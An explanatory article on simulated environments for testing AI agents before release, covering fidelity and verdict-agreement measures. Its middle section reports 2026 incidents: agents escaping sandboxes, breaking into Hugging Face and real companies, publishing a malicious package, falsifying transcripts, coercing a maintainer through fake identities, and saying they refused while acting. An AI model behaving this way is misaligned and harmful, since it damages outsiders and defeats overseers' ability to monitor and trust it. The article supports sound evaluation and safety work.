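# Simulated environments for testing AI agents before deployment

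## What a simulated test environment is and why unreleased agents need one

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool call is a request to an outside program, for example to run a command, send an email or query a database. Agents now write software, answer customers and operate websites on people's behalf, and their mistakes can delete files or send money to the wrong account. Developers therefore try out a new agent in a simulated test environment before they release it. The environment includes the task, the scoring and everything the agent can observe and act on during the test. Its software, data and people stand in for real ones, so an agent can issue a refund without moving any money.

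Testers use a simulated environment to learn how an agent will behave in deployment, meaning its use on real tasks by the public or inside the company that made it. An environment's fidelity is how closely its test results match the agent's behavior in deployment, for a stated purpose. A low-fidelity environment can make a harmless agent look dangerous or let a dangerous one pass.

### The agent loop

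*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of how agents handle work such as refunds for an online shop. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she cannot have both, she wants whichever saves her more money.

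The agent works through this in a loop. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides each turn of the loop into five steps: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it has stored about the task, proposes an action, checks the proposal against rules and the tool's required format, and executes it. Executing the action changes both the environment and the agent's memory, and the next turn starts from there. In Mei Davis's case, the agent looks up her account, reads the order, works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tells her both amounts, waits for her answer and files the return. Filing it changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the shop doesn't allow exchanges on orders with that status. If the agent had filed the exchange first, the return, which saves her more, would no longer have been available.

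The order's status is part of the environment's state, which is the set of facts that actions change and later tool calls must reflect. A tool takes the current state *s* and a call *a*, and returns a new state *s′* and a result *o*. The result of the tenth call therefore depends on the state left by the first nine.

### Why questions are not enough

Testers of earlier language models could mostly write a prompt, collect a response and mark it. This stops working when an agent's correct tenth step depends on the previous nine. If the agent has three sensible tool calls to choose from at each step, 3⁹ (19,683) different histories can lead to the tenth. To test that step, the tester has to choose one history in advance, and the agent might never have reached it. The tester can instead take the recorded history of a real session and have the new model generate the next step, a technique called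 resampling. But if that step is a tool call, something still has to supply the result.

Errors carry over in the same way. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a shell command that fails for lack of permission. The agent misses the error message and keeps issuing commands that assume the change was made. In another example, an agent migrating a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. Deleting an old backup can be a good step, so the command alone doesn't show that it comes too early here.

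In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with the same independent probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, so it completes *t* steps with probability *pᵗ*. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success is about 90% over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. Its chance of success drops to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and then show that accuracy does not stay constant. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

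Models that reason before answering did not show that effect. They still have to work with the consequences of their past mistakes, though, because the order is still marked as returned. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the assumption that errors are independent as only a useful null model. It reports that long runs tend to end either well or badly derailed, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the derailment. An average error rate from short questions would not show which runs will derail.

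A model's account of what it would do is also a poor guide to what it does. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it received the scenario as a task, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. Every model asked the user less often when it had the tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but 4.2% of its tasks. The experiment does not identify the cause, since the task version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. The gap appears where the user's wishes are ambiguous, which is fairly common at a refund desk. It is not a general failure to follow rules, since three of the models applied explicit written policies with at least 97.3% balanced accuracy.

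In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tried to get six models to misuse sensitive records in simulated workplaces. In some runs, all six carried out the forbidden action through tool calls but refused the request in their closing message. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two small open models similarly refused prompts in text-only form but committed violations on them once tools were available. Newer models may do better, but testers would have to check their actions as well as their messages to find out.

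### The parts of a test environment

The refund test has six parts: a task, tools, state, simulated people, a boundary and scoring. The task is Mei Davis's request, written so that only one outcome satisfies both her wishes and the shop's rules. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change records. The state is a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can see only through the tools.

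A second language model plays the customer. It follows a hidden instruction that sets her wishes and mood (she is in debt, sad and gives very short replies). It sees the conversation but none of the tool calls. Using a model this way is convenient, but it is also a weak point, since *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated customers to be unreliable proxies for human ones.

The boundary, or sandbox, keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. It takes little work to build for the refund test, because the tools are Python functions that edit a made-up database and aren't connected to a payment system. Containing an agent that can run arbitrary commands takes much more work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends strictly isolating the agent's files, network and credentials. It also recommends two separate sandboxes, one to test whether the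 agent attempts unsafe actions and one to test whether an attacker can induce the agent to bypass its controls.

Yao and colleagues score the agent by comparing the final database with the one correct version and checking that the agent told the customer both sums. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates why the database needs checking with the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Yao and colleagues point out that checking the end state can still miss policy violations. An agent that files the return without waiting for the customer's yes has broken the shop's policy but still gets full marks. To catch that, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls.

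Testers also have to repeat each task, since the same model behaves differently from run to run. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed on three in a row only about 42% of the time. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

### The testers' dilemma

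The most faithful way to test an agent would be to run it on the live systems it will use, but this is too risky for an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, explains the problem using the coding agent that OpenAI's own staff use. A typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. If an untested model makes those calls on live systems, the test itself could cause the harms that testers are trying to forecast, such as leaked information or damaging changes. If testers try to rebuild the outside world instead, they may find it infeasible to reconstruct its exact state.

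If a shop tests its refund agent on the live system, a bad run sends real money to the wrong people. The shop can easily copy its own database, but the agent will also query a card processor, a courier's tracking service and an email provider, and the shop cannot copy the state of those systems at a given minute.

Some actions are easier to test live than others. Xu ranks them by how reversible they are, from read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments. A tester might therefore give the agent read-only access to real systems. This removes much of the danger, but the agent could still leak what it reads, and the test can't show what it would do if it could change things. Monitoring the agent closely after release comes too late, because problems reach users before the developer knows about them, a drawback Anthropic lists. The remaining option is to test the agent in an inexact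 copy of the world, and testers have to find out how much the inexactness matters.

### Two meanings of "cannot take real-world actions"

A developer who says that an agent under test "cannot take real-world actions" may mean that a rule or a technical barrier stops it. For example, the agent may have a working command line and browser in a sandbox that cuts them off from the outside. The developer may instead mean that nobody has connected the agent to anything yet. A shop's agent, for instance, may not have a login to the payment system, so there is no access to block.

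A barrier between an agent and real systems protects outsiders only while it works, and in 2026 several agents under test did reach real systems. Even a working barrier spoils the measurement if no simulated system replaces the real one. For example, a refund agent that calls a blocked payment tool gets an error, so the testers see how it responds to a failed payment when they wanted to see what it does after a successful one.

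Agents can also behave differently when they are stuck. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents office tasks with an official route and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. When they blocked the official route, the share of runs in which agents took the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. A sandbox that refuses ordinary requests might create the same pressure by accident.

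An agent that is not connected to any tools can do no damage, but it stalls at its first tool call because no result comes back, so the tester learns only what it would try first. In principle, simulated tools prevent both the damage and the stalling. They return a plausible result and update the simulated state so that the run can continue.

### Capability and propensity

Some tests measure a model's capabilities, and others measure its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a model is able to do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a stricter definition of capability, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The refund agent can pay out against the rules, but the shop needs to know how often it will. Evaluation has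 concentrated on capabilities, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes, although some failures come from a model's propensities rather than a lack of ability.

A capability test needs realistic obstacles. A model will look too dangerous if the simulated company network is easier to break into than real ones, and too weak if the tools or grading are faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. It scored 95% after a researcher at Anthropic found problems in the grading and the tasks, and the team moved to a less restrictive set-up. The model does not have to believe the simulation is real, as long as it makes a full effort, so testers can tell it that it is being tested, encourage it to try hard and give it more computing time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires methods of this kind, according to the Future of Life Institute's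 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The tests must draw out what the model can do, minimise deception by the model, and match both the resources of people who might misuse it and the setting in which the developer expects it to be used.

Urging the model to misbehave would ruin a propensity test, which would then measure the response to the urging. The test has to match deployment as the agent sees it, including the instructions, the alternatives and any sign that someone is watching. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to achieve this by keeping the temptation out of the prompt. In one task, a cloud service is running out of budget. The prompt states the job, and the agent learns from the files and tools that it could request an extension or quietly take credits from another team. Across seven such tasks, ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs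 (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those.

That rate depends on which situations the researchers chose and how often they included each one. It shows that such behaviour occurs without heavy prompting, but it does not estimate how often a deployed agent would do the same, which depends on how often real work presents a budget shortfall and an unguarded account. This problem affects capability tests less, since one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something.

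### Evaluation awareness

Propensity tests face a further difficulty called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort test transcripts from real ones, it relied largely on crude clues such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Some models can tell tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review. A model that behaves well because it has spotted the test may stop behaving well after release. A test can also overstate bad behaviour, because a model may take a contrived scenario for fiction and play the villain, a confound that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call roleplay. Evidence that a model recognised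 a test does not by itself establish that the result is wrong, since the model may not have acted differently because of it.

Evidence on how well a simulated environment predicts an agent's behaviour after release comes from several sources. Incident reports show what agents did when a boundary failed, but only in cases that somebody noticed. Side-by-side trials, which run the same task in simulation and in reality, give the most direct comparison available, but only for tasks that are safe to run for real. Detection studies measure whether models can tell a test from deployment. Controlled experiments vary what a model believes about its surroundings and record how its behaviour changes. Developers can also use a simulated deployment to forecast rates of misbehaviour, then check the forecasts against real use after release, as Williams and colleagues did for OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

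## Incidents in which agents under test reached real systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, each disclosed that AI agents had acted on real systems during tests. The incidents differ in what the testers had intended. OpenAI had isolated its agents, and they broke out. Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet connection, but they did. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In October Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases, in which agents were working on live websites.

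Most of these tests measured hacking skills. In a common exercise, capture the flag, the agent has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off the classifiers, the programs that block dangerous uses of the released product. The agent has then been told to attack something, and only its training and the sandbox protect outsiders.

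### OpenAI and Hugging Face: agents that broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct route to the public internet, but the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal server that supplied it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identifies previously unknown flaws in that server as the agents' main way out.

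The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluation organisation, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit did not allow it to complete the task. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They noticed one another's activity on the software server and turned the server into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

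OpenAI says the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

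Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Along the way, they used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

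Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI began an internal investigation on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July the two companies established that they had found the same stolen credentials. This was 12 days after the agents first reached the internet.

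OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the online files its task required, so it tried to compromise the software server to reach them. By 26 May other agents had got online that way, and an internal team had seen both the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

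After the discovery, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the software server from the research environment. It initially denied all outbound network access, and it required a stronger type of sandbox for every workload. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. The roughly 1,300 transcripts it had were so long that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The transcripts were also not fully trustworthy. Some agents had developed a way to run one command while the record showed another, and METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even a little falsification means that testers can no longer rely on transcripts to find problems the scoring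 misses.

### Anthropic: isolation that existed only in the prompt

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

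The same outside firm, Irregular, had built all the test environments. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but did not specify which systems were in scope. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke into it in four runs. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. An internal research model that also could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real, but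 it usually continued when Anthropic resampled the run. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Claude Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an account to do this, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before finding a free email provider that did not require one. Early on it reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026.

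The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the incidents at the time. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. About seven months passed before anyone discovered the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic found no further case of similar severity.

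Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that nothing around it was real. In September, after experiments on what the models had believed, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked, which is compatible with the new explanation but calls for a different fix.

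The incidents also show a drawback of realistic test environments. Designers give simulated companies convincing details so that the results carry over to real ones, but this means an agent can't tell that it has left the test just because a target looks real. This does no harm unless the agent can reach real systems, where it can more easily mistake a real company for part of the test. A prompt that says everything is simulated makes this mistake more likely.

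Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds any, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and required the teams it had reassigned to meet security criteria before returning to their earlier work. METR signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

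### The UK AI Security Institute: internet access on purpose

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills, in 122 runs with seven models. No boundary failed, because the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and because a human attacker would have it too. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

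In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so live access also linked test runs that were meant to be independent.

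The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI but was not designed to protect outsiders, such as the volunteer maintainer, whom agents could reach through an open connection.

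On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff terminated every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

There was a reasonable case for allowing access. An agent that can't download ordinary tools may fail at an attack that a criminal with the same model could complete, and a government that relied on the result would underestimate the danger. But the testers gained this realism by putting people at risk who had never agreed to take part. AISI had considered this risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

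AISI testers now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of test. The institute is also introducing finer network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, as reported in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Based on the accompanying experiments, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that testers count such actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the victims as simulated in its reasoning.

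### Live websites as practice material

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases, some from evaluations and some from its staff's own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

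Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking incidents. It withheld the names of the organisations and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have little information to check that assessment against.

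An agent tested on live websites may submit a form to a real agency, and the tester can't undo that the way they can restore a simulated shop's database after every run. This can happen even when the task only requires reading, if the agent is able to submit forms. Testers might still use live websites because they cost nothing to build and are what a browsing agent will face after release.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is stricter than AISI's approach, which still permits access when a tester can justify it. It is also safer for outsiders if the cut-off works, but tests of web browsing now depend on the quality of imitation websites.

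### Tasks with no permitted solution

In many of the runs that went wrong, the agent had no way to finish its task as intended, or thought it had none. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model could not reach their simulated targets. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that every solution lay outside the permitted scope. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment with blocked official routes suggests the same pattern. Besides producing bad data, a broken task can lead a capable agent to spend hours probing the boundary of its environment. Checking beforehand that each task has a solution takes fairly little effort and reduces this risk.

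It would not be enough, though, because AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Incident reports also start from the runs that went wrong, so they contain little information about agents that gave up on an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that METR studied, and most of them never joined the message board.

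As another precaution, testers could tell the agent what is off limits. Neither Anthropic's prompts nor AISI's did this clearly, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that this precaution would work, because METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

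### Why the incidents do not give rates

Incident rates calculated from the AISI and Anthropic reports differ by a factor of nearly two thousand, mostly because they cover different kinds of runs. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. All 122 runs had open internet access and a hard hacking task. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%, but that total includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online. To calculate a comparable rate, Anthropic would need to know how many of those runs had both an open connection and an obstructed task.

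The cases are not independent. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one agent's sustained activity. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared tools, stolen credentials and assignments, so they are closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions. All the counts also depend on what the testers found, and Anthropic's changed within weeks.

Neither percentage is much evidence about ordinary use, where people rarely ask an agent to break into a computer and the safeguards are on. Anthropic tested its safeguards against its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, while the classifiers that supervise autonomous work in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. AISI likewise says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The October cases are closer to everyday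 work, since some arose in internal use, but they can't be used to calculate a rate without the total number of tasks.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incident revealed. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise is a simulation, and the models' output described it as one before they did any harm.

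## What fidelity means and how it is measured

How well Anthropic's new exercise predicts behaviour on real networks depends on its fidelity. The word refers to several properties, and a test environment can have one without the others.

### Validity for a stated purpose

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in simulations of factories, queues and fire departments. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) states that a simulation is valid only for a stated purpose. If it has to answer several questions, it must be checked against each one. It can also be accurate under one set of conditions and wrong under another.

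The simulated shop in τ-bench might be valid for testing whether an agent follows the rule on returns and exchanges, because that depends only on the order records and the conversation. It is probably a worse guide to how the agent handles angry customers, because a language model plays the customer. It can't show what the agent does when the card processor stops responding, because it has no card processor.

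Sargent wants the acceptable margin of error set before work on the simulator begins, or soon after. For example, a shop might require the simulated rate of wrongful refunds to fall within half a percentage point of the real one. Testers who choose the margin after seeing the results can call almost any simulator good enough. A simulator is invalid if it misses the margin under even one set of conditions, and meeting it under many conditions doesn't guarantee that it will do so under the rest.

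Testers can reject a valid simulator, which wastes work, or accept an invalid one, which could put a dangerous agent into use. Sargent calls the probability of accepting an invalid simulator the "model user's risk" and says testers must keep it small.

All of this requires data from the real system. When nobody can collect any, Sargent thinks very high confidence is usually out of reach, and recommends comparing the simulator with other valid models. But two simulators can share a flaw. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of smart-home agents, found that a second simulator's results never contradicted the first's, even when tests on real devices showed that both were wrong.

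### Looks, responses and verdicts

An environment looks real if the agent, or a judge reading the transcript, can't tell it from deployment. It responds correctly if each tool call produces the same result and change of state as in the real system. Its verdicts are right if the same agents pass and fail in it as in deployment. A release decision depends on the verdicts being right, but testers often measure how real the environment looks instead, because they can do that without running the new agent on anything real.

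A simulator that looks more realistic can be less responsive to an agent's actions. Some developers test self-driving software inside a world model, a generative model that produces video of what would happen after each action. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Vista and Epona. Vista's video was closer to real footage on the standard measure (151.3 against 159.4, where lower is better). But it showed the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight manoeuvres. If driving software brakes inside Vista, the simulated car may therefore keep going. Two models aren't enough to establish a general relationship between realism and responsiveness.

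Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. A world model learns from recordings what tends to follow an action, so its predictions are reliable only for actions that the recorded drivers took in similar situations. They call the missing actions the action-coverage gap. A tool simulator that imitates the logs of an earlier agent would have the same gap. If a more capable agent issues a command that its predecessor never tried, the simulator's output is a guess, and new dangers are likely to come from such commands.

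Looking realistic doesn't guarantee that a simulation gives accurate results either. In the OpenAI study of simulated deployment, a detector classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, so the two looked about equally real. Yet Williams and colleagues report that one of the method's forecasts of misbehaviour was 21 times too low.

Even when an environment responds correctly, the test can give the wrong verdict. In SWE-bench, models fix reported bugs in real open-source software, and an automated grader runs each project's own tests on the result. The code really runs, so the environment's responses are about as faithful as they could be. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the models' fixes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.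 That gap is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that had already gone into the software. Passing the tests was easier than satisfying the maintainers, who could reject a fix for poor code quality or for breaking other code.

The same thing can happen when the environment leaves something out. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists in agents that defend computer networks. It concludes that a high-fidelity copy of the network helps but is not sufficient, because the gap between simulation and reality also depends on how designers define the agent's task, including what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. If the simulation contains no ordinary users, for example, an agent can learn to stop attackers in ways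 that would also disrupt normal traffic. Agents may also exploit quirks of a crude simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network.

A simulator's correct verdict on an agent is weak evidence that the simulator looks or responds realistically, because its errors can cancel. For example, tools that make a task too easy can offset a grader that is too strict. Williams and colleagues note that two sources of error in their own forecasts could offset each other in this way. The errors might not cancel for a different agent, so a simulator that was right only because they did is an unreliable test of the next release.

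Robotics researchers disagree about how much realism a simulator needs. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that more detailed physics did not help when training robots to navigate in simulation. It slowed the simulator, and the robots learned its inaccuracies. This result concerns training, where speed matters more than in testing. *PolaRiS* (2025), which concerns testing, found that realistic rendering improved the match between simulated and real results, although other factors also mattered. Rendering matters for a robot that steers by camera, but for an agent that reads database records, accurate records probably matter more.

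### Verdict fidelity and false clearance risk

Zhan and colleagues turn agreement between verdicts into two measures. Take a scenario *x* and a property to check, such as "the agent pays no refund without the customer's consent". The simulation gives a verdict of pass or fail, and so does reality. Then:

Verdict fidelity = Pr[simulated verdict = real verdict]

False clearance risk = Pr[real verdict = fail | simulated verdict = pass]

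Verdict fidelity is the share of scenarios that have the same result, pass or fail, in simulation and in reality. False clearance risk is the share of scenarios passed in simulation that fail in reality. The two measures can give very different impressions when failures are uncommon.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 scenarios and would fail 30 of them in reality. In the simulator, it fails 10 of those 30 and 10 others that it would pass in reality.

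| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree on 970 of the 1,000 scenarios, so verdict fidelity is 97%. A program that simulates nothing and passes every scenario would also have a verdict fidelity of 97%, because 970 of the scenarios pass in reality.

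False clearance risk does separate them, at 20/980 (about 2%) for the simulator and 30/1,000 (3%) for the program that passes everything. But 2% makes the simulator look better than it is, because it missed 20 of the 30 real failures. A tester should also report this miss rate, which is 67%. Half of the simulator's 20 alarms were false, but that matters little if a person can review 20 transcripts.

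False clearance risk also depends on how common failures are in the chosen scenarios. Suppose the same simulator, with the same miss and false alarm rates, is used on a harder set in which the agent would fail 300 of 1,000 scenarios. It misses 200 failures and passes about 893 scenarios in total, so its false clearance risk is about 22%. A figure from routine tasks therefore can't be carried over to dangerous ones. Zhan and colleagues treat each value as applying only to one question, under the exact conditions that produced it. The choice of property can matter just as much. In one set of 240 smart-light trials, they counted 240, 20, 42 or 0 false clearances depending on which property they checked.

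Sometimes the real verdict can't be established, for example when the camera doesn't show whether a light is on. Zhan and colleagues count these cases as abstentions and exclude them from both probabilities, but they publish how many there are. Otherwise a tester could drop every scenario that was hard to check and report almost perfect agreement. The number of passes has to be reported too, because a simulator that hardly ever passes anything can also produce a misleadingly good figure.

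Testers have to run scenarios in the real world to find out which ones an agent fails there after passing them in simulation. When that is too dangerous before release, they have to wait for deployment data or extrapolate from safer tasks.

### Forecast rates, rankings and realism

A pass or fail on each scenario may be more than a developer needs, or less. To decide whether a problem is tolerable, it needs a rate. Williams and colleagues compare a forecast rate *f* with the realised rate *r* by taking whichever ratio is larger:

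Multiplicative error = max(*f*/*r*, *r*/*f*)

A perfect forecast scores 1. If a shop forecasts 2 wrongful refunds per 10,000 and gets 6, the forecast scores 3. The difference is only 0.04 percentage points, but over a million refunds it adds up to 400 unexpected wrongful refunds. The ratio doesn't work when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half an event to the count and one to the number of runs. No failures in 1,000 runs then becomes a rate of about 0.05%. The measure gives the same score to a forecast that is three times too high and one that is three times too low. A safety team should care more about the low one, so it also needs to know the direction of the error.

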